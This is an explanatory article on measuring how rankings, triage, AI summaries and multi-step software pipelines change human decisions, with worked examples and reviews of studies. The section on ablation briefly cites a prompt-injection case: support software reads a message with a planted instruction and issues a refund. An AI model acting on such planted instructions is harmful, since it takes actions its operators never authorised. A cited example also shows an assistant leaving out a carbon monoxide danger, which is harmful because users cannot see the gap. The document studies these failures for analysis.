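Ranking software leaves every case on the list, but people may not get to the bottom. *Position bias* is the effect of a case's place in a list on the chance that someone chooses it. It is hard to measure from ordinary records because good ranking software puts the best cases at the top, and people would choose those cases more often even if order had no effect.

The usual model divides a choice into two parts. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, state it for search results, but it works in the same way for job candidates:

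chance of choosing a candidate = chance of examining that position × chance of choosing the candidate once examined

The chance that a recruiter examines a position in the ranking depends only on the position, and the chance that they then choose the candidate there depends only on the candidate. Records usually show whom the recruiter chose but not whom they examined, so a recruiter who didn't choose someone may have rejected them or never looked at them.

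Random swaps can separate the two parts. Suppose software ranks candidates for many similar vacancies, and swaps its top two in a random half of the lists. Recruiters then choose candidates at these rates:

| | Shown at the top | Shown one place lower |
|---|---|---|
| Software's favourite | 30% | 18% |
| Software's runner-up | 20% | 12% |

Moving down one place reduces either candidate's chance of being chosen to 60% of what it was (18 ÷ 30, or 12 ÷ 20), so recruiters examine the lower position 60% as often as the top one. In the same position, the runner-up is two-thirds as likely to be chosen as the favourite (20 ÷ 30, or 12 ÷ 18).

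In the software's normal order, recruiters choose the favourite 30% of the time and the runner-up 12%, a 2.5-fold difference. This is the product of a factor of 1.67 (1 ÷ 0.6) from position and a factor of 1.5 from the candidates' own appeal. Swapping the top two lowers the favourite's rate by 12 percentage points, so in at least 12% of lists the swap changes whether recruiters choose the favourite.

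The swaps show only how likely recruiters are to look at one candidate relative to another. The same choices could come from recruiters who always look at the top candidate and look at the next one 60% of the time, or from recruiters who look at the top candidate in 80% of lists and the next one in 48%.

### Swaps in a working marketplace

*Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) describes an experiment at Thumbtack, a website where people hire plumbers, cleaners and other professionals. Half of the searches kept their normal order. In the other half, the software picked one of 11 pairs of positions at random and swapped the professionals in them, if the list was long enough. Ten of the pairs were adjacent, from positions 1 and 2 down to 10 and 11, and the other was positions 11 and 19.

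Demsyn-Jones compared distant positions by multiplying the ratios between neighbours. If people examine the second position 60% as often as the first, and the third 70% as often as the second, they examine the third 42% as often as the first. This avoids moving the best result far down the list, but errors in the individual ratios can build up.

Position bias was large near the top and levelled off further down. It was much smaller than the company had earlier estimated from non-random data, which mixed the effect of position with the effect of the professionals' quality. The swaps lowered the share of visitors who contacted a professional by only an estimated 0.47% in relative terms (p = 0.09).

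Shuffling the whole list would be simpler to analyse, but it could change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Demsyn-Jones points out that customers who notice a senseless order may stop trusting it and start reading more of the list. Swapping just two adjacent items is much harder to notice.

A company may not need to run new swaps. Agarwal and colleagues show how to use records from periods when a website ran several versions of its ranking software. If one version would put a result third and another would put it fifth, the choice of version works like a random swap, provided that each version received the same kinds of searches. An auditor could apply this method to a hiring platform that has already tested new versions on random groups of users.

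The simple model is probably wrong in places. Among Thumbtack customers who had scrolled past at least ten professionals, contacts still fell more steeply down the list than the company's estimate of quality did. Position may therefore affect how people judge results they have seen, although the company's estimate may also miss part of what makes a professional good. The size of the bias can also vary with the task, as *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) found for web searches. In hiring, candidates also compete for limited places, so a swap can hurt one candidate by making a rival more visible.

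### Hotels in random order

The travel website Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 Expedia hotel searches, about a third of which showed hotels in random order. In the random lists, customers clicked on hotels in the top five positions about 6 percentage points more often than on hotels below position 20. Once they had clicked on a hotel, its position made no clear difference to whether they booked it.

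This fits the idea that a ranking mainly affects what people examine. In the lists Expedia ranked by relevance, position seemed to affect bookings even after a click, because the hotels at the top were better matches. An analyst with only those lists would have overestimated position's effect.

Ursu also investigated why people click near the top. Expedia sometimes inserted an advertisement for an unnamed hotel, which pushed the hotels below it down one place without changing their order. Customers clicked less on a hotel that had moved down. The move gave them no reason to think worse of the hotel, so the more likely explanation is the effort of going further down the list. The data include only searches with at least one click, so they leave out people who gave up straight away.

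Good options may lose the most from a low position. Greminger (2022), in *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings*, reanalysed 51,510 of the randomly ordered searches. Moving down one place lowered the chance of a click by about 0.08 percentage points for a hotel with unattractive features. The drop was twice as large for a typical hotel and more than three times as large for a very attractive one. The simple model predicts this pattern, because people were unlikely to choose an unattractive hotel even if they saw it. If the same is true in hiring, a ranking error does the most harm to the candidates recruiters would have liked best.

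### Rankings of people and jobs

*Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 142 people shortlisted invented candidates for ten jobs. Each participant saw lists of either 10 or 20 candidates and chose either one or three. If order and quality made no difference, half of the chosen candidates would have come from the bottom half of the list.

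| | Share of chosen candidates from the bottom half |
|---|---|
| Jobs where candidates differed a lot in suitability | 18% |
| Jobs where candidates were similar | 31% |
| Full details hidden until the participant clicked | 22% |
| Full details visible | 27% |
| Participants told that an AI had selected the candidates | 24% |
| Participants not told | 25% |

Fabris and colleagues interpret the gap between 18% and 31% as a difference in position bias. But the lists put more suitable candidates nearer the top, within each ethnic group if not overall, so participants had a good reason to choose from the top when candidates differed a lot. Hiding each candidate's details behind one extra click also made people choose more often from the top. This effect is more convincing evidence of position bias, because it doesn't depend on the candidates' quality.

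Changing the order of the same candidates had a large influence on who made the shortlist, which is the clearest evidence that order mattered. When the software tended to put European candidates first, participants were 22% less likely to shortlist a non-European candidate than a European one. When it tended to put non-European candidates first, the gap was only 1%. Favouring non-European candidates in the ranking therefore removed their disadvantage without giving them an advantage. The participants were not professional recruiters, who might read further down a list.

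A larger simulation also found that the effect of a ranking depends on the job. Its 1,079 online participants each chose four people from lists of three women and seven men, according to a conference presentation of the study. The lists used the order from the freelancing site TaskRabbit, a random order, or an order designed to give women more prominence. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) reports that the last order generally helped the under-represented group, but that its effectiveness depended heavily on the job and the candidates' profiles.

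Order can matter even when people have a lot at stake. In *Order Effects and Employment Decisions*, Ajzenman, Elacqua and colleagues evaluated a national programme in Ecuador that changed the order of teaching vacancies on a job application website, showing one group of teachers hard-to-staff schools first. They found that order affected teachers' real choices of where to work, which people presumably make with more care than a hotel search.

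Recent tests on hiring platforms usually compare two versions of the software. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) describes a live test that randomly assigned employers to an existing ranking method or a new one based on a small language model. Employers with the new method kept 7.07% more of the candidates they were shown, in relative terms. As with ICE's revision of its detention tool, the higher agreement doesn't show that employers deferred more to the software, because they may have seen better candidates.

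Randomising by employer prevents anyone from seeing both versions, but the two groups may still affect each other through the candidates. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports a four-week experiment that randomised recruiters on a job-matching platform but measured outcomes for job seekers. Some job seekers heard from recruiters in both groups, which makes the groups harder to compare. The estimated effect on whether job seekers left the platform was not statistically significant.

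### How triage changes the reader's threshold

Triage also changes the mix of cases a person sees. If software sends the most suspicious breast scans to one radiologist, that radiologist will see cancer more often than a colleague with an ordinary list. The two may then judge the same scan differently, even if it carries no score or label.

Such a change can be reasonable. Suppose a faint shadow is ten times as common in scans with cancer as in scans without it. The chance that a scan with the shadow shows cancer depends on how common cancer is in the whole list:

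| Scans with cancer in the list | Chance of cancer when the shadow is present |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 50% | 91% |

A radiologist who recalls women for more tests when the chance of cancer is above 10% should ignore the shadow in the first list and act on it in the others.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested radiologists on an extreme version of such a list. It contained old scans of 379 women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years and 379 who stayed healthy. Three radiologists, who did not know that half the women had cancer, first read the scans in the usual way, with two independent readings and a discussion of any scan that either reader flagged. Six weeks later, they read the scans again with advice from an AI system.

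| | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 (61%) | 6 (2%) |
| Study without AI | 307 (81%) | 124 (33%) |
| Study with AI | 284 (75%) | 53 (14%) |

Compared with the original screening, the radiologists found 75 more cancers but recalled 118 more healthy women. This suggests they had lowered their threshold for recalling someone, probably because they gradually noticed how common cancer was. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, and its advice partly reversed this change. With its help, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had found before.

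The difference from the original screening is only suggestive evidence about the effect of the mix of cases. The original readings came from different radiologists, who had information about symptoms and past biopsies that the study left out. They also knew that their decisions would affect real patients. Triage in practice would rarely produce a list in which half the women have cancer, so any effect of the mix is likely to be smaller.

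A hospital could test this directly by randomly assigning a few medium-risk scans to either a high-risk or a low-risk list, without marking them. If radiologists recalled more of the women whose scans were in the high-risk list, the surrounding cases would be the cause. The hospital could add only a few scans, because adding many would change the mix of cases in the list. The same problem affects the bypass test in hiring, where 45 weak applicants in a pile of 145 could make a recruiter easier to impress.

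### When order only changes speed

Sometimes reordering cases changes no decisions. Hospitals use software to move suspected emergencies to the top of a radiologist's reading list. If the radiologist reads every scan that day and would reach the same conclusion at any hour, the software changes only when each patient gets a result. An earlier result may save someone's life, even though the share of decisions changed is zero.

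Delay can change a decision when places run out. Suppose a doctor reads 12 referrals in an order set by software and thinks eight of the patients need a scan the same day, but the scanner has only five free slots. The five of those eight whose referrals the doctor reads first will get them. The software's order determines which patients are scanned, even though it changes neither the doctor's opinion of each patient nor the number of scans.

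Delay can also change the facts. A job applicant may accept another offer before the recruiter reaches their file, or a child may be injured while a report waits. In some offices, a case closes or a default decision takes effect if nobody reads the file by a deadline.

Researchers can check for these effects by randomising the order of cases with nearly equal scores, then comparing decisions on those that came early and late. They need to choose a time limit for the outcome beforehand, because the order can change when someone is released without changing whether they are released. For example, a judge might release someone whether the file arrived on Monday or Thursday, but that person would be free on Tuesday only if it arrived on Monday.

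## Summaries, which decide what facts a person sees

A person who opens a case may still read only a summary of it, and the summary can change their decision without recommending anything. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) gives an example from an AI assistant's answers, which raise the same problem. A user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain, and the assistant replies, "Under an eave or awning." The reply contains no false statement, but it leaves out the danger of carbon monoxide, and the user has no way to notice the gap.

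### Measuring changes to the text

Summaries can depart from their source in at least four ways, and researchers have a measure for each.

| Change | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Omission | Share of summaries that leave out at least one fact from a list of critical facts drawn up beforehand |
| Tone | Share of summaries whose overall tone (positive, neutral or negative) differs from the source's |
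| Extra weight on early material | Share of summaries that resemble the beginning of the source much more than the middle |
| Added error | Number of statements that the source contradicts or doesn't support |

Checking for omissions by hand is slow. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) automates the check by changing one fact in the source, for example turning "three quarters" of schools into "two thirds", while keeping the summary fixed. A language model then calculates how probable the summary is given each version of the source. The probability should drop sharply if the summary states the fact and change little if the summary omits it.

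In medicine, AI summaries may leave out facts more often than they invent them. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts, and they reported missing information more often than invented information. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that AI-written notes most often left out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and the symptoms patients described. The notes could therefore omit more of the relevant facts about a patient whose problems are mainly social than about one with an abnormal blood test.

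Error counts need interpretation. One of the chart summaries described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record said "moderate", which could easily change the treatment. By contrast, one of the most frequent errors in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* was filling redacted gaps in the notes with guesses such as "headache" (15 cases). That error would not occur in a hospital where the software sees the complete notes.

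### From changed text to changed decisions

None of these measures shows whether anyone decided differently. For that, researchers can randomly assign some readers to the summary and others to the full source:

effect of the summary = decision rate with the summary − decision rate with the full source

This is an average effect, so opposite changes can cancel out here too.

A large change in the text may have little effect on decisions. Cahyono found that one model left a critical fact out of 64% of its answers, up from 16%, when a saved note said that the user preferred short, simple answers. Another language model then played the user and made a plan from each answer. Between 20% and 23% of these plans were harmful or uninformed, whatever the saved notes said about the user. The model playing the user probably already knew many of the missing facts. A person might not, and Cahyono did not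 test human readers.

### Buying from a review or from its summary

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured how summaries changed the text and how those changes affected people. They had language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. They found that 26.4% of summaries differed in tone from the source, and 10.1% gave extra weight to the beginning of the source. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reported 21.9% and 5.9%. The figures rose because the later version added two newer models, which changed the tone of more than 40% of the interviews.

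Some of these changes in tone may be labelling errors. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the tone of each text, and its labels matched customers' star ratings for 92% of 500 test reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of sources and 8% of summaries independently, about 15% of pairs would seem to differ in tone even if no summary had changed it. Three of the original four models had tone-change rates of 14.5% to 16% on the reviews. The errors are probably not independent, since an ambiguous review tends to produce an ambiguous summary, but the true rates could be much lower than the published ones.

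A change in tone can also be fair. One of the study's examples is a tablet review that begins with praise and ends with the customer returning the tablet. The review was labeled neutral, while its summary, which mentions the return, was labeled negative. This change would hardly mislead someone deciding whether to buy the tablet.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or summaries of those reviews. The researchers chose extreme examples in which the summary had turned a negative or neutral review positive. People who read the summaries chose to buy in about 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the reviews, and were willing to pay 4.5% more. The published abstract describes the gap in purchases as "32% more likely", but it is 32 percentage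 points, or about 62% in relative terms.

In their reply to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic of 78 for this experiment. With two groups of equal size, that implies about 660 choices, or nine or ten per person. The test treats each person's choices as independent of one another, so it overstates the certainty, although a gap this large would probably remain significant after a correction. The summaries were also shorter than the reviews, and the experiment did not include summaries that kept the original tone, so it cannot show how much brevity contributed.

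The 32 points apply only to the selected summaries. In the earlier version's figures, each of the four models turned a negative or neutral Amazon review positive in about 4% of cases. If every such summary had the full effect and the others had none, summaries would raise purchases by only about 1.3 percentage points overall (0.04 × 32). Even that may be too high, because the models more often turned positive reviews neutral (6% to 21% of cases), which would tend to discourage buyers. Summaries could therefore change many purchases while leaving total sales about the same.

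### Tone and placement

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, isolated the effect of tone by editing Amazon's AI summaries of four products so that the positive and negative versions covered the same features. Their 278 participants rated how likely they were to buy each product for a friend, on a five-point scale. They did this first after reading the seller's description, again after seeing either the summary or four customer reviews, and finally after seeing the other.

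The summary moved ratings in its own direction by an average of 0.6 points. The published statistical model implies large differences around that average:

| Movement in the summary's direction | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summary shown before the reviews | 0.30 points | 1.35 points |
| Summary shown after the reviews | 0.21 points | 0.56 points |

Positive summaries may have had less effect because participants had just read the seller's favourable description. The effect of placement matters for any office that puts a summary at the top of the file. Customer reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second, and when the reviews and the summary disagreed, the reviews moved ratings about twice as far.

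Participants ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even in an experiment where the summaries sometimes had more influence. Asking people what they relied on could therefore underestimate a summary's effect. Because the researchers chose the summaries' tone, the experiment measures how strongly people respond to a slanted summary, not how often real summaries are slanted.

A summary may influence people even when they can see the material behind it. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) compared people who saw search results with people who saw the same results below an AI summary. The summary drew only on the headlines and snippets on the page, so it added no facts. Reading times did not differ significantly. Any effect on attitudes must therefore have come from emphasis, repetition or the summary's apparent authority.

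Some evidence also comes from real purchases. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* found that Amazon's summaries gave fake reviews too much weight. After Amazon introduced the summaries, sellers who manipulated their reviews improved their sales rank more than their competitors did. This is consistent with summaries changing what people buy, but those sellers may have bought more fake reviews at the same time.

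### Experiments with clinicians

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* compares eight physicians' answers to questions about patients' charts when they had the record alone and when they also had an AI summary. Eight physicians are too few to rule out a modest change in accuracy. Those with a summary could still check the record, so the comparison doesn't cover a physician who reads only the summary.

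*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) used a design that can separate the influence of a summary from that of advice. In the study, 35 medical providers decided which life-saving treatments 12 simulated trauma patients needed. They worked on some cases without AI, on others with an AI display that brought the patient's information together, and on the rest with that display plus recommendations. Comparing the first two conditions measures the influence of organising the information, and comparing the last two measures the influence of adding recommendations. The distinction could matter in law because some AI statutes exempt certain tools that only summarise.

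### Restoring one fact at a time

If a summary does change decisions, researchers can look for the omission responsible by putting facts back. Imagine a short summary of a child-protection referral that leaves out three facts. A teacher saw a bruise on the child's back, a parent told the school that the child had not had any accidents, and the family has stopped answering calls from a nurse. The agency randomly assigns supervisors to different versions:

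| What the supervisor reads | Share who investigate |
|---|---|
| Summary | 30% |
| Summary + bruise | 34% |
| Summary + no accidents | 31% |
| Summary + unanswered calls | 40% |
| Summary + bruise + no accidents | 50% |
| Summary + all three facts | 60% |
| Full file | 64% |

Restoring the facts one at a time adds 4, 1 and 10 points, 15 in total, but restoring all three together adds 30. Children often get bruises from falls, and a parent's remark about accidents means little if there is no injury, but the two facts together suggest that someone hurt the child. An analyst who tested only single facts would conclude that the unanswered calls were the most important omission, even though the bruise and the parent's remark together matter twice as much. The last four points, between the summary with all three facts and the full file, must come from something else, such as tone, order or a fact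 not on the list.

Starting from the complete version and deleting one fact at a time gives a different wrong answer. If the unanswered calls always add ten points, deleting the bruise lowers the rate by 19 points, deleting the parent's remark lowers it by 16, and deleting the calls lowers it by 10. These add up to 45 points, which is too high because the first two drops both include the joint effect of the bruise and the remark. The errors reverse when facts duplicate each other. If a doctor had reported the same bruise, restoring either report alone might have the full effect, while deleting only one from the complete version would have none.

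Testing every combination solves this but soon becomes impractical. Three facts need eight versions of the summary, and ten facts need 1,024. Even a single comparison takes about 2,100 supervisors per version to reliably tell 34% from 30%. Researchers can instead use a language model as the reader. Cahyono describes a 2026 study by Kim, Lee and Lee that counts a fact as critical if removing it reverses a model's decision. This is practical to repeat for many combinations, but a warning about carbon monoxide may make no difference to a model whose training covered the danger, even when a person needs it.

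Restoring a fact also makes the summary longer and may draw attention to that fact. A version with an irrelevant fact of the same length would show how much of the change comes from the extra text alone.

### Every summary leaves something out

A peer reviewer of Alessa and colleagues' study objected that summarising always involves choices about emphasis, and that the study had no human summaries for comparison. The researchers replied that a summary of a review should keep the review writer's judgment, and that every part of an interview is equally valid. The point about reviews is reasonable, but the one about interviews goes too far. The editor handling the paper pointed out that summarising an interview would be pointless if all its parts were equally valid.

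Much of the gap between a summary and its source comes from summarising itself, whoever does it. In the referral example, supervisors investigate 30% of the time with the AI summary and 64% with the full file. Suppose they would investigate 54% of the time with a colleague's summary of the same length. Then 10 of the 34 percentage points come from using any summary, and 24 come from using the AI's instead of the colleague's. The AI's influence is 24 points if the office would otherwise have asked a colleague for a summary, and 34 if supervisors would otherwise have read the whole file.

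Human-written summaries contain errors too. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports a hallucination rate of 40.6% in human-written summaries of cancer research for the public, compared with 9.6% in AI-written scientific summaries. But the two sets covered different material, and the human writers had probably added explanations for lay readers, which the measure counted against them. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used a fairer design, in which a clinician and GPT-4 each summarised the same 70 simulated patient records, and three other clinicians rated the summaries without knowing who had written them.

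*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) found that specialists preferred summaries written by other specialists, although they could tell human from AI summaries only 64% of the time. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (2026), Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues also asked physicians to judge paired AI and human summaries, from 99 emergency visits. All of these comparisons assess the quality of the summaries. To measure influence, researchers would have to give each physician only one version and record the treatment they chose.

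The human and AI summaries should be about the same length. Across Cahyono's models, notes about the user's preferences or anxieties made answers 14 percentage points more likely to miss a critical fact, but only 3 points more likely among answers of equal length. An AI summary half as long as the human one might therefore look worse because it is shorter, which the office could fix by asking for more words. Researchers also need several human writers, because a single writer's habits could make the AI look unusually good or bad.

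Alessa and colleagues argue that people can't realistically write summaries at the scale on which companies use language models. Where that is true, the alternative to an AI summary may be a quick skim of the full source. An experiment that gives supervisors an hour with a file they would normally skim in five minutes would then exaggerate how much information they lose by relying on the AI summary.

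## Removing or replacing one step of a pipeline

A recruiter or supervisor often sees the result of several software steps. A hiring system might rank the applicants and then write a summary of each one. A trial that withholds all this output measures the influence of the whole system, but it can't show which step mattered. Engineers investigate that with *ablation*, which means removing or replacing one component and observing what changes.

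### The basic procedure

The analyst keeps the inputs fixed, removes or replaces one step, reruns everything after it, and compares the results. The later steps have to run again because their output might change too. For example, if a system ranks applicants and summarises only the top 50, an applicant who moves from 80th place to 20th should also get a summary.

The step that carries out a harmful action is often not the step that caused it. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of customer-support software that reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a refund. The software decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Rewriting the confirmation would not prevent the refund, and the step that issues the refund only carries out the earlier decision.

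Language models can give different outputs for the same input, so one rerun is not enough to measure a step's effect. Suppose a pipeline rejects an applicant in 90 of 100 unchanged reruns, and in 60 of 100 reruns with a neutral ranking. The original ranking raised this applicant's chance of rejection by 30 percentage points. An analyst who ran each version only once would have a 54% chance (0.9 × 0.6) of seeing two rejections and concluding that the ranking made no difference.

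The rerun also has to start from the same state as the original run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this on simulated tasks in which software tools sometimes failed at random. The researchers saved 24 states partway through and restored several copies of each. The copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the random number sequence, and restoring it made all 24 match the original run.

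None of these differences changed the final result of a task, so checking only the outcomes would have missed them. The test shows why an analyst should compare an unchanged rerun with the original before changing anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found several methods for rerunning AI systems from partway through, but none with reported results on how closely an unchanged rerun matched the original.

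### Choosing a replacement

The result of an ablation depends on what takes the place of the original output.

| Replacement | Example for a ranking step | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | No list, only a search box | The effect of having the step at all, including any disruption from its absence |
| Neutral substitute | A list in random order | The effect of the information in the ranking |
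| Corrected output | The order that a panel of experts would choose | The effect of the step's errors |
| Earlier version | Last year's ranking software | The effect of the update |

Suppose recruiters interview 40 of 100 well-qualified applicants when they use the current software's ranking. They would interview 30 with a random order, 45 with a corrected ranking and 38 with last year's software. The current ranking therefore adds ten interviews compared with a random order, its errors prevent five, and the update added two. A rejected applicant who complains about a mistake needs the comparison with the corrected ranking, while a company deciding whether to keep paying for the software may care more about the comparison with a random order.

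Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe ChainSWE, a test in which AI systems tried to fix a series of bugs in the same program. The systems fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each task began with a corrected version of the program, but only 36.5% when it began with the version their own earlier repairs had produced.

Deleting a step is difficult because the next step usually needs some input. Replacing a missing risk score with zero may make "no information" look like "very low risk". The software fault in Allegheny County had a similar effect.

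Researchers who study the inside of language models face the same problem. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, compare the activity of a component when a model reads a true statement with its activity on a matching false one. They place any replacement value on a common scale:

dose = (replacement value − midpoint) ÷ (half the difference between the true and false values)

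Suppose the component's value is 6 for the true statement and 2 for the false one. The midpoint is then 4 and half the difference is 2. A replacement value of 4 gives a dose of 0, which removes the signal. A value of 2 gives −1, the same as the false statement. But a value of 0 gives −2, which pushes the model twice as far towards "false" as the false statement would. An analyst who set the component to zero and treated this as removing the signal would overestimate the component's importance.

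### Two steps and one rejection

Suppose hiring software ranks a qualified nurse 80th out of 100 applicants and writes a summary that leaves out her nursing licence. The recruiter rejects her. How much each fault contributed to the rejection depends on how the office uses the ranking and the summary.

In Office A, the recruiter reads only the summaries of the top 50 applicants, so either fault is enough for a rejection. In Office B, the recruiter reads the full files of the top 50 and the summaries of everyone else, so the nurse loses her interview only because both faults occur.

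| Ranking | Summary | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Rejected | Rejected |
| Corrected | Original | Rejected | Interviewed |
| Original | Corrected | Rejected | Interviewed |
| Corrected | Corrected | Interviewed | Interviewed |

In Office A, correcting only one step doesn't change the decision, so each step seems to have no effect, although together they caused the rejection. Tort law has special rules for this situation, called *overdetermination*, in which two or more factors were each enough to produce the decision. In Office B, correcting either step reverses the decision, so each seems to have the whole effect, and the two effects add up to twice the total.

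A component's *Shapley value* is its average added contribution over every order in which the components could be added. To calculate it here, start with both steps corrected and put the original outputs back one at a time, counting a rejection as 1 and an interview as 0. In Office A, whichever fault goes back first produces the rejection, and the other adds nothing. In Office B, the first adds nothing and the other produces the rejection. Each fault goes first in one of the two possible orders, so in both offices:

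Shapley value of each step = (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = ½

Shapley values always add up to the total effect, which makes them a reasonable way to divide credit or costs. But they are the same for both offices, even though Office B could have prevented the rejection by fixing either step and Office A would have had to fix both. A Shapley value of one half also doesn't mean that fixing that step would have given the nurse a 50% chance of avoiding rejection.

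A separate figure for the *interaction* distinguishes the two offices:

interaction = result with both faults − result with the ranking fault only − result with the summary fault only + result with neither

This gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in Office A, where the faults duplicate each other, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 in Office B, where they have an effect only together. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) reports a "synergy index" alongside Shapley values for a similar purpose, though only for simulated agents.

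Shah checked a Shapley calculation on an artificial process that ended badly only if two steps both went wrong. Each step went wrong 30% of the time when the software repeated it, so both went wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). In the run under study both had gone wrong, which raised the chance of a bad ending from 9% to 100%. The two steps share this increase of 0.91 equally, so their exact Shapley values are 0.455 each. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. The method uses a random sample of the possible orders because a process with many steps has too many to test.

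### Finding the step behind a failure

Most recent work on this problem concerns AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a person. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset for testing methods that look for the cause of a failure. It contains 184 failures of multi-agent systems, and human annotators labelled the agent and step responsible for each.

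The simplest methods ask a language model to read the log and identify what caused the failure. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares these with a causal method that estimates which steps affected which, weights each agent by its Shapley value, and simulates what would have happened if a step had gone normally. The dataset has one set of failures from automatically generated systems and another from hand-built systems, which tend to have much longer logs.

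| | Right agent, automatic | Right agent, hand-built | Right step, automatic | Right step, hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Language model reads the whole log | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Language model reads step by step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | 48.5% | 56.8% | 36.2% | 18.2% |

The causal method found the right step more often than the other methods, but was still wrong most of the time. Ma and colleagues say it beat the other methods on every measure, but reading the whole log found the right agent more often in the automatic systems. They tested on only a tenth of the failures, about 18 cases, so the percentages are very uncertain.

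A more practical test used the diagnoses to repair 50 failed runs. A language model rewrote the step that the method had identified as the cause of the failure, and the researchers reran the task from there. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 18.3% after a random change and 15.4% with no repair. This suggests that the diagnoses were useful, but a random change is a weak comparison because a careful rewrite of some other step might also have helped. A fairer test would have the same language model rewrite a randomly chosen step with equal care.

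Ma and colleagues also removed four parts of their method one at a time. Accuracy at finding the step in the automatic systems fell by 8.1, 11.7, 13.9 and 5.8 percentage points. These drops add up to 39.5 points, more than the full method's accuracy of 36.2%. As in Office B, the parts depend on one another, so adding up the drops counts some of the effect more than once.

The annotators' labels are themselves judgments about what caused a failure. A later dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids this weakness by creating the failures. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the dataset's makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 that failed as a result. The cause of each failure is therefore known. But this selection leaves out cases like Office A, where correcting one error would not have prevented the failure, so a method could do well on this dataset and still fail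 on overdetermined decisions.

Shah's method reruns the agent from a chosen step many times instead of judging the log. Rerunning from an early step also repeats the later ones, so the early step can seem to matter when only a later one does. Suppose a run ended in a refund that depended only on the second of three steps, where the software chooses a refund 30% of the time. Rerunning from the first or second step lowers the chance of a refund from 100% to 30%, while rerunning from the third leaves it at 100%. Shah therefore blames the latest step that still makes a clear difference. This rule correctly identifies the second step here, but it would also identify only the second if the refund had needed errors in both of the first two.

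An auditor who can't edit or replace the components can sometimes learn something by changing the inputs. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) adds fog, blur or noise to images and checks whether each component's output stays consistent with its output for the original image. A component's score is based on how often its output changed in the runs where the system failed. The main test was a railway vision system with an object detector and five classifiers, which read details such as the number on a speed sign. Only two of the classifiers were used. The detector had the highest score under all ten kinds of distortion reported in the paper. Under fog, for example, it scored 0.45, while the two classifiers scored 0.30 and 0.10.

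These scores don't show what caused the failures. If fog hides a speed sign from the detector, the system never calls the speed-sign classifier, and the method counts that as a fault in the classifier too. Giving the classifier the correct part of the foggy image would show whether it could have read the sign. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their method finds correlations, not causes. They also checked it on a group of three image classifiers, where it estimated each one's accuracy to within two percentage points. That shows the counting works, but because the classifiers didn't depend on one another, this check doesn't test whether the method can trace a fault from one component to the next.

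### Effects that pass through a clinician

Replacing an AI recommendation can change an outcome directly or by changing what a person does later. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) isolates the second effect, using a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each of up to 20 rounds, an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician accepts it or chooses another.

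Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died, but the patient would probably have lived if it had recommended E. The method compares three versions of events:

| Version | AI's actions | Clinician's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | C, then as recorded | As recorded |
| Alternative | E, then whatever would follow | Whatever would follow |
| Mixed | C, then as recorded | Copied from the alternative version |

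If the patient has a 60% chance of survival in the mixed version, the *clinician-specific effect* is 0.60. The clinician's different choices would have given the patient that chance even with the AI's actions unchanged.

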